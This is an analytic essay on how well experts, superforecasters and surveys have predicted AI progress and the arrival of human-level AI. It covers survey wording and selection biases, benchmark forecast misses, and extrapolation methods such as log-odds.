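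These results are strong evidence against the claim that forecasters choose dates near the end of their lives. They are weaker evidence against the looser idea that people prefer a date they will live to see, because a young forecaster could choose a date twenty years away and still expect to see it. Kelly also offers an explanation that doesn't involve fear of death, which is that people find it hard to picture a world without themselves and so place whatever they imagine within their own lifetimes.

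### The spreadsheet error

Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, found a spreadsheet error in the 2012 paper that undermined its comparison of experts with everyone else. The published data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning roughly that it appealed to an expert's intuition and gave no other reason. That column marked 62 predictions, the same as the number of "experts" in the paper.

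A journalist who relied on an expert's hunch could therefore count as an expert, and a professor who gave an argument could count as a layman. Good, Kurzweil, Brooks, Schmidhuber and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Such duplicates made up just over a tenth of the data, and Grace found other people who seemed to be in the wrong group. Because the groups didn't separate experts from laymen, the comparison didn't show that the two think alike.

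Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the forecasters did for a living. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a good deal. Armstrong still saw a preference for predictions 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except "others", but he called the data "incredibly sparse". There were only about thirteen AGI researchers, so one person's prediction changes that group's percentages by about eight points.

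Sotala credited the discovery to the decision to publish the data, but warned readers not to conclude that experts are good at predicting when AI will arrive. The experts still contradict one another, many of their predicted dates have passed without human-level AI, and the psychological reasons to expect poor predictions don't depend on the data.

### Who becomes an expert, and whose date gets published

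The groups may differ because AGI researchers know something that makes an early date more likely, or because people who already expected an early date became AGI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains the second possibility. Someone who thinks machines will match people soon has more reason to enter AI than someone who thinks it will take two centuries. Among those who enter AI, the people who expect it soonest have the most reason to choose AGI. Even if nobody reasons badly, the experts' average date will then be earlier than the date randomly chosen people would give if they knew everything the experts know.

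To estimate the size of this effect, AI Impacts compared the groups' predictions since 2000. The median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for "others", a group of only six. AI Impacts treats the gaps as rough upper limits on the effect, about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several decades between AI researchers and everybody else. It concludes that AI researchers' predictions are probably too early by "roughly decades". This estimate is rough because the same gaps would appear if the researchers knew more than the other groups. It also depends on outsiders having no reason of their own to name late dates, and people who have never followed AI may well underestimate the technology.

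Separately, early dates reach the public more often than late ones, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons. People who expect AI in ten years are more worried or excited than people who expect it in a hundred, so they write more about it, and publishers prefer alarming books. Record-keepers add to this bias. An earlier version of the MIRI data counted Kurzweil's side of his bet with Kapor as a prediction but left out Kapor's, although Kapor had also made a claim about 2029.

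Some late dates never get recorded. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who each write a book about the year 2050 and who each expect human-level AI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the other five will describe a world without it, and nobody will record them as forecasters of AI. If each author has the middle of a decade in mind, the median of all ten dates is 2050, but the median of the recorded dates is 2025.

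Surveys should be less affected by this, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and answering takes less effort than writing a book. AI Impacts therefore compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. The survey dates were 7, 11 and 23 years later in three cases, two years earlier in one, and within the range of the statements in the other three. AI Impacts puts the difference at about a decade on one page and at less than a decade on another.

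How much each of the two effects matters depends on where a date comes from. An AGI researcher's date in a bestselling book may be early for both reasons, while any bias in the median of an anonymous survey of AI researchers should come mostly from their choice of career. Neither effect proves that experts' dates are too early overall, because researchers can be more optimistic than outsiders and still underestimate what machines will do next.

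### Famous claims and a forgotten poll

The best-known overpredictions in AI come from a few eminent people. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky, who helped propose the Dartmouth workshop on AI, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be mostly solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, although he later disputed the quotation.

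In the early 1970s Donald Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. He asked when a computer would show intelligence at the level of a human adult. Almost nobody chose ten years or less, and most chose fifty years or more, which meant the 2020s or later. A reader who knew only the statements by Simon and Minsky would have wrongly thought that the whole field expected human-level machines before 1990.

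The famous claims were unusual even among public predictions. AI Impacts' edited data include six predictions from before 1980, and all six were for AI in less than 30 years, the median for the whole dataset. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is only 1.6% (1/2⁶). The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because the forecasters knew and influenced each other.

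Michie's poll also came about seven years after Simon's book, when researchers had already run into some of the obstacles that Dreyfus described. Part of the contrast may therefore reflect disappointment in the field rather than a difference between prominent and ordinary researchers. But the poll rules out the common story that AI researchers as a group have promised human-level machines within twenty years since the 1950s.

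### How the question changes the answer

Modern surveys cover many more people, but small changes in wording can move the resulting dates by decades. Researchers can ask for the year by which the event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens within twenty years. Someone with a settled opinion would give consistent answers to both questions.

AI Impacts gives each version of the question to about half of its respondents, and the version that names years produces later dates. One possible reason is that people asked when the chance will reach 50% assume it will get there fairly soon, while people given a list of near years tend to answer with low probabilities. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, a reissue of a survey from 2012–13, asked only when the probability would reach given levels. Respondents expected the probability of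 high-level machine intelligence to reach 50% between 2040 and 2050. The version that names years might have produced a later date.

The definition matters even more. Müller and Bostrom define "high-level machine intelligence" as one that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts uses the same term in its surveys for something harder to achieve. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines it as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

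In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some of the 2,778 researchers in their 2023 survey when it would be feasible for machines to do all tasks, and others when it would be feasible to fully automate all occupations. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years.

The gap is hard to defend logically. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect machines to outperform people at everything, including AI research, and still be unable to automate some jobs for generations. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily believed this. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar opinions,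 and most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

The questions about occupations also brought particular obstacles to mind. Before respondents dated the automation of all jobs, they dated it for several specific ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they thought would be among the last automated. Tversky and Kahneman's work on unpacking suggests that this affects the dates people give, though it doesn't tell us which dates are better. Someone who has just thought of a difficult job will probably give a later date, while someone asked about "every task" may think of the impressive things AI already does and give an earlier one.

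Other answers are not fully consistent with each other. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that respondents to the same survey expected machines to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, three years longer than they expected machines to take to surpass people at everything.

News reports usually give only one of the two headline dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, observes that the date for all tasks gets much more attention than the date for all occupations. A reader who sees "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" is therefore seeing the earlier of two answers to questions that should have been nearly the same.

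### How hundreds of answers become one date

Adamczewski also shows that the published date depends on the analysts' choices. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The analysts fit a smooth curve through the three points to estimate the probability for every other year. They then combine the curves and find the year in which the combined probability reaches 50%.

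The year when the respondents' average probability reaches 50% may differ from the typical respondent's own date. Suppose three researchers give human-level AI by 2040 chances of 90%, 40% and 35%. Their average is 55%, so the combined curve passes 50% before 2040. But two of the three put the chance below 50%, so the median of their individual dates falls after 2040. Both methods are legitimate, but a few very confident respondents can make their results differ widely.

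A single date also doesn't show how uncertain the respondents are. In the 2023 survey, the combined probability for all tasks was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Someone preparing for human-level AI might care more about the earlier date.

### The dates from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts and its collaborators have asked nearly the same questions in four surveys. AI Impacts ran the latest in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, reports on it. The table also includes a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that Zhang's team reworded or altered many of the questions.

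| Survey | 50% chance of all tasks | Years ahead | 50% chance of all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 |
| 2019 (different wording) | 2060 | 41 | not comparable |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Some reports round the 2022 survey's date to 2060. The date for all tasks hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came 17 years closer in a little over two years. The most obvious cause is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. But AI Impacts also changed whom it surveyed, from authors at two machine-learning conferences in 2022 to authors from six conferences and journals in 2023.

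Unlike the all-tasks date, the date for all occupations first moved later, by almost thirty years between 2016 and 2022. Anyone following only the occupations question would have concluded in 2022 that researchers were becoming more doubtful about AI. In the 2024 survey, the two dates were still 56 years apart, about three times as far as the all-tasks date had moved in eight years. Comparisons between surveys are therefore reliable only when the surveys use the same question.

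The latest figures were already more than eighteen months old when they appeared. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on the Romanian site Playtech, describes a newer poll that gives a much earlier date. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22% said that AGI already exists. Another 24% expected it within two years and 19% within three to five, so about two thirds thought it was here or at most five years away. But the sample is small, and AGI in this poll meant a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much less than doing every task better and more cheaply.

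A more demanding definition again gives a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts that a panel made in spring 2026 for AI that is better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that such AI arrives before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with top records in past forecasting tournaments.

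### Who answers the surveys

Surveys reduce the influence of people who seek publicity, but the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that surveys can introduce another influence unnoticed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on expert surveys to suggest that human-level machines were likely by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini reply that ideas about a singularity were common among the respondents. If respondents based their dates on Kurzweil's curves, the surveys make his argument look like independent scientific opinion.

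Only 31% of the people invited to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey replied, and about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the two had organised. Doubters were unlikely to attend those conferences, as with the workshop that Vinge described, and were probably less likely to reply to the survey. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged this problem.

The objection is weaker against AI Impacts, which invites people because they have published in general AI research. But for the 2024 survey it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which it analysed 1,580. A low response rate can distort the result a great deal. If 30% of those invited expect human-level AI by 2045, and they are twice as likely to reply as the others, they will make up 46% of the respondents (0.6 / 1.3).

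In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace writes that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the surveys' method. Grace and colleagues compared response rates in 2023 and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This is reassuring, but researchers can only compare traits that they can look up for people who never replied, and those traits don't include beliefs about AI.

The distortion might also run the other way. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey think it underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to at the conferences from which AI Impacts takes its names. These companies' public statements suggest that their staff expect early dates. And if the respondents were mostly believers in a singularity, it would be odd for half of them to put the automation of all jobs near the end of the century. The review *Artificial General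 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists both the overrepresentation of optimists and the effects of wording as weaknesses of expert surveys, though only the size of the wording effect has been measured.

### What a steady drift can show

If forecasters use their information well, their probability for a fixed event should not move in a direction they can predict. Someone who is sure of saying 60% next year has no reason to say 40% now. So when the date that experts give keeps moving closer, a reader might conclude that the experts are slow to learn and that the true date must be earlier still.

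Large changes are allowed as long as the possible ones balance out. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI by 2060 a 30% chance. There is a 20% chance of a breakthrough next year, which would raise the figure to 70%, and an 80% chance of no breakthrough, which would lower it to 20%. The average of next year's probabilities is then the same as today's:

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%

If the breakthrough happens, the forecaster's probability will jump, even if the earlier figure was reasonable. A long series of moves in the same direction would be evidence of a mistake, especially if an observer could have predicted them.

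By this standard the surveys are weak evidence. All four moves in the table are towards an earlier date. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. Two were of only a year, and the 2019 survey used different wording. The largest followed the release of ChatGPT, which surprised many people. The further move of five years in 2024 could mean that researchers had reacted too slowly, or that there were more surprises in 2024.

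The rule holds for probabilities but not exactly for median dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 45% chance of arriving in 2030 and a 55% chance of arriving in 2100, so the median is 2100. News next year is equally likely to raise the chance of 2030 to 60% or lower it to 30%. Those average 45%, as the rule requires, but the median will either jump to 2030 or stay at 2100. The forecaster can therefore expect the median to move 35 years earlier on average, without having made any mistake.

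Median dates can also move later for a good reason. If someone thinks there is a constant 3.4% chance each year that human-level AI will arrive, their median wait is twenty years. Each year that passes without it leaves the median wait at twenty years and moves the median date a year later. The old joke that AI is always twenty years away may therefore describe people who honestly admit they don't know how close the goal is. Repeating the same forecast still counts against anyone who claims to see steady progress towards a known finish.

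A proper test would require asking the same people every year for their probability of the same event, such as machines doing every task by 2060. The direction of change is clear enough, since respondents in 2016 gave about a 50% chance by 2061 and those in 2024 gave that chance by 2042. But because AI Impacts questions a new group each time, its surveys can't show whether individuals changed their minds or how predictable the changes were.

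Projecting the drift forward is no more reliable. Between 2016 and 2024, the predicted date came closer by a little over two years per calendar year. At that rate, it would equal the current date in about 2030, or in early 2027 at the faster rate since 2022. The two results differ by three years because they use different starting points, and neither is based on any information about what AI can do.

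### Forecasters whose dates moved later

Researchers' dates have moved earlier in every survey, but those of the hobby forecasters on Metaculus have not. One long-running question there asks when a "weakly general" AI will appear, meaning a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, score well on a school exam and learn an old video game, among other things. The median answer was about 2026 in spring 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, and August 2028 by late July 2026. Another question asks when the first general AI system will appear and sets a harder test, which includes assembling a model car from instructions. Its median was about 2031 at the beginning of 2025 and October 2032 in July 2026.

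So the harder event stayed about six years away for a year and a half, like the event with a constant yearly chance. Forecasters may have seen less progress than they had expected. The questions themselves may also be a reason, because one system has to meet every condition and somebody has to run the tests. A model that could pass most of the tests wouldn't settle the question if it hadn't been trained to assemble a toy car.

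Over much of the same period, the researchers' date moved from 2059 to 2042. The two groups' dates therefore moved toward each other, although the questions are too different for the remaining gap of about ten years to mean much. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so people who find AI exciting are probably overrepresented, perhaps more than in a survey sent to every author at a conference. But they can revise a forecast on any day, and they earn points for accuracy on questions that are settled within a few months or years, which gives them some of the feedback that most AI researchers lack.

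## How to detect underprediction of what AI systems can do

Forecasting questions that close within a year or two, like many on Metaculus, can reveal underprediction. Each forecaster gives a range of likely scores for the best AI system on a particular test at a set date, and the actual score can then be compared with that range. Since 2021, several organisations have collected such forecasts. Most of the results have been above the group's median forecast, whereas an unbiased group should see only about half above it.

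Counting hits and misses on predictions with deadlines can show overprediction but hides most underprediction. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions made from 2018 to 2025 as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Each prediction names an event or a threshold and gives it about a year. If the event comes late, the prediction is a miss, but if it comes after one month instead of the expected eleven, the prediction is still a hit.

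### The contest of 2021

Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest to forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. The participants came from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, and each question had $5,000 in prizes. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the first forecasts with the results.

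| Benchmark | Task | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Understanding videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying pictures that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

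The forecasters had given almost no probability to results as high as those achieved on MATH and MMLU. They had not expected a score above 50% on MATH until 2025. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and Steinhardt had found even the 2025 forecast surprisingly high.

Part of the miss was bad luck, because Google published its MATH result of 50.3% on the day the question closed. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range forecasters could draw. Eli Lifland, who took part, thinks a wider range might have covered the MMLU result but probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, who worked without this limit. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

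The second year's forecasts were better. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, which was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast (*AI forecasting two years in*, 2023), so he had slightly overpredicted. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd's MATH forecast was a little higher than his. Its median for that date was 76.3% and its lower quartile was 70.7% (Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*), so the crowd overpredicted too. On MMLU, the Hypermind forecasters were again far too low. In July 2022 their median for the following year was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing systems would give 74.2%. Another participant suspects that displaying the current score next to the question on Hypermind pulled less informed forecasters down towards it.

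Steinhardt had also published his reasoning, which shows how a careful forecast can be too low. He listed several possible improvements to the systems, estimated the gain from each, and assumed that only some would happen, but most of them did. He also left one out because he forgot that larger models are usually trained on more data.

### Superforecasters and experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on threats to humanity. For four months they forecast in teams and exchanged written arguments, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else. The participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

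Superforecasters and AI experts predicted when a single AI system would pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews and learn an old video game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the median of nine AI experts was 2046. Superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and five AI experts gave a 9% chance.

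*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and AI experts argued for four months without either group materially moving the other. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody will soon prove them wrong. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for the AI system fell by 38%, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%. Agreement within a group of skilled forecasters is therefore weak evidence that the group is right.

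Participants who expected late dates argued, among other things, that Kurzweil and others had made wrong predictions and that forecasters of advanced AI had a poor record. They used past overprediction as one reason to forecast slow progress.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group of forecasters had assigned to what AI achieved. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 now have answers.

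| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same people overpredicted progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 and the experts' was 600,000. So a general inability to imagine technical progress can't explain the low AI forecasts. In each of these cases the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more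 accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual members of both groups did no better than a formula that continued the current trend, partly because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

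Forecasts of distant events were sometimes inconsistent. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100. The AI experts gave 15% and 5%. Any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

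People who expect fast progress do not always underpredict it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* grades forecasts from a survey of 421 people, many of them fairly new to AI research. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. They answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (*How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). The table shows their forecasts for the end of 2025.

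| Benchmark | Task | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning research, where human experts score 1 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
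| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with answers a program can check | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of these forecasts were almost exactly right, two were clearly too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score to 24%, while the survey was open. On Cybench, many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a system that wins hacking competitions would attract scrutiny. Some also argued that the test was hard but didn't check how fast scores were rising. Respondents who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted higher scores than the others but were no more accurate.

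The Forecasting Research Institute collects monthly forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The late 2025 survey included a question about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier systems had together already solved three, so the progress experts expected to take five years amounted to solving a few more problems.

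The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon also soon looked too low. This horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes with an 80% success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best system was at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

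Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, has graded his own forecasts. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the hype of company bosses. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, now says he was too cautious. In August 2025 he had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For LiveCodeBench Pro he had forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average, and he puts the best score at 53% a year before that. (This is higher than the institute's figure, but the benchmark's problems change over time and the institute counts only the hard ones.)

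Todd did better on the time horizon, where his forecast of six hours still looks reasonable. Two of his five formal forecasts fell outside his stated range, and both were much too low. He thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He was grading himself and others after the results had favored his view, but he gives most of his forecasts as numbers that readers can check.

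### The date for solving a famous problem

The largest error may turn out to be in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, according to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems (seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize), in about 2054. In 2023, respondents had said it would take 27 years, which meant 2050. If the questions were the same, this date moved later while the survey's date for all tasks moved earlier.

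In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an AI system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, a question about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In October it claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems. Independent mathematicians have not yet validated the Navier–Stokes proof, and doing so could take several years. If the proof is correct, the forecast was about 28 years too late. If it isn't, the forecast could still be right, although a large number of smaller results would make a wait until the 2050s seem less likely.

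Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having ideas that nobody has had before. Armstrong and Sotala drew a similar line between grind and insight. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". One bold forecast that came true is weak evidence of skill, for the same reason that Dreyfus's success in 1965 was.

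### Exponential growth bias

Kurzweil argues that forecasts are too low because people expect growth to be linear. Experiments support part of this. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a rising series and asked them to extend it by intuition. One series was a pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so five years later the index would be about 22,000. It was not unusual for two thirds of participants to guess less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them in advance did not improve their guesses, and neither did everyday experience of things that grow.

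The participants had nothing to gain from low answers, and the subject had little to do with AI, so this is good evidence that the habit is real. It is weaker evidence about professional forecasters, who can multiply 148 by 2.7 five times on a calculator and get the right answer whatever their intuition. The habit should most affect people who forecast AI from a general impression, as some respondents did for Cybench.

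Exponential growth bias can't explain every low forecast either. It applies to quantities with no apparent upper limit, such as computing power or METR's time horizon. A test score can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster who projected exponential growth in scores would soon overpredict.

### Expecting the old trend to return

A forecaster can understand exponential growth and still choose too low a rate. Todd says that in early 2025 he did not know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last or return to the older pace, so he often forecast something halfway between. Those forecasts were too low because the faster pace continued.

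The time-horizon forecasts show how much depends on the growth rate. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours at the end of December means doubling every seven months, while Todd's forecast of six hours means doubling every four months. Both forecasts are exponential, but over three years the slower rate multiplies the horizon by about 35 and the faster one by about 500.

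Expecting a burst of progress to fade is often sensible, because unusual results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks a fast and a slow trend are equally likely to continue and puts the median between them. If the fast trend continues, the forecast will be too low, as it should be half the time. Expecting a slowdown becomes a bias only if the forecaster keeps doing so after several chances to learn that it hasn't come. A single low forecast from early 2025 is not evidence of this bias, but the Hypermind forecasters' second large miss on MMLU is.

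### Reading a bounded score as a straight line

Todd also made the mistake of measuring progress in percentage points. A system that goes from 2% to 4% on a test has doubled the number of problems it solves, even though the gain looks tiny. He now thinks an equal step from 10% would reach 20%, not 12%. That rule works for low scores but fails for high ones, since doubling 60% would give 120%.

Log-odds handle both ends. If p is the share of problems solved, the log-odds are:

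L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of p are zero when p is 50%, fall without limit as p approaches zero, and rise without limit as p approaches 100%. A straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped logistic curve when plotted in percentages.

FrontierMath's hardest problems, known as Tier 4, make a good test. The best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026, or about 4.3 points a month. A forecaster in May could extend that trend in a straight line to September and predict a score of about 65%.

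In log-odds, the score had risen from ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 to ln(0.48/0.52) = −0.08, or 0.286 a month. Four more months at that rate would bring it to 1.07, which is a score of 74%.

| Method | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Straight line in percentages | 65% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 74% |
| Reported score | 97.6% |

The better scale removes 9 of the 33 points of error. The remaining 24 could mean that progress sped up. A score of 97.6% is 3.71 in log-odds, so the score rose more than three times as fast after May as before.

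But the test itself also changed. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, issued a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, and the September score is for that set. Suppose a third of the old problems had faults that made them impossible to get right. A score of 48% would then have meant solving 72% of the sound problems, and 5% would have meant 7.5%. Repeating the calculation with these figures gives a forecast of 91% for September. The one-third share is invented, but uncorrected faults on that scale would account for most of the error, so forecasting a test score also involves predicting whether the test will change.

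### Taking "I see no way" for "it is far off"

Experts sometimes predict a late date for a technology because they don't know when it will arrive. *Overconfident Pessimism*, a 2012 essay, describes computer scientists who agree that the future is very hard to predict and then state confidently that a particular technology is more than fifty years away. These views conflict, because someone who knows little about when a thing will happen should give a wide range that includes both early and late dates.

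The essay's best example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. Wright wanted to fly, so he had no motive for doubt. The essay suggests that he was so close to the difficulties that he treated his failure to see a solution as evidence that it was far away. Kurzweil's "scientist's pessimism" is much the same idea. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said in 1933 that anyone who expected power from splitting atoms was talking "moonshine". A reactor produced electricity eighteen years later.

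Social reward may add to the error. A commenter on the essay argues that scientists learn to sound sceptical, and that people agree with both "we know very little" and "it is fifty years off" without noticing the contradiction, because both sound sceptical. A scientist who predicts something that fails to happen looks like an enthusiast, while wrongly predicting that it won't happen does much less damage to their reputation.

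These stories show that the error is possible, but not how common it is. People collect failed denials because they are funny, and nobody collects the many correct ones. Commenters on the essay raised this objection and gave counterexamples. The first moon landing looked a few years away five years before it happened, and cheap flying cars still don't exist. The author withdrew an accusation that the scientists were overconfident, because supporting it would require knowing how their other predictions had turned out.

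Confident denial is sometimes right. Nobody will build a perpetual-motion machine, because physics rules it out. Engineers can calculate that travel near the speed of light would take far more energy than any practical engine supplies. A late date for an AI ability needs a similar calculation behind it, or at least a named obstacle and an estimate of how long it will last. The researchers whose median forecast for a major theorem was 2054 may have had such reasons, but we can't tell from the median alone.

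### One slow input in a sound model

In her 2020 Biological Anchors report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI might become powerful enough to transform the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how the estimate works and why it now looks too slow.

GPT-3, the most advanced AI of the time, took about 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. Cotra first estimated how many operations a far more capable system would need. She made several guesses based on biology, such as how much computation a human brain performs, and combined them in a weighted average. She then estimated how fast the available computing power would grow. That depends on how much companies spend, how quickly computation gets cheaper, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for the same result. Her median date for such a system was in the early 2050s.

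The structure has held up well. AI has improved since 2020 largely because companies built enormous data centres, and her assumptions about spending and prices were close to what happened. But she greatly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that better algorithms would let a given amount of computation do 30% more each year, while Epoch AI later estimated 200% more.

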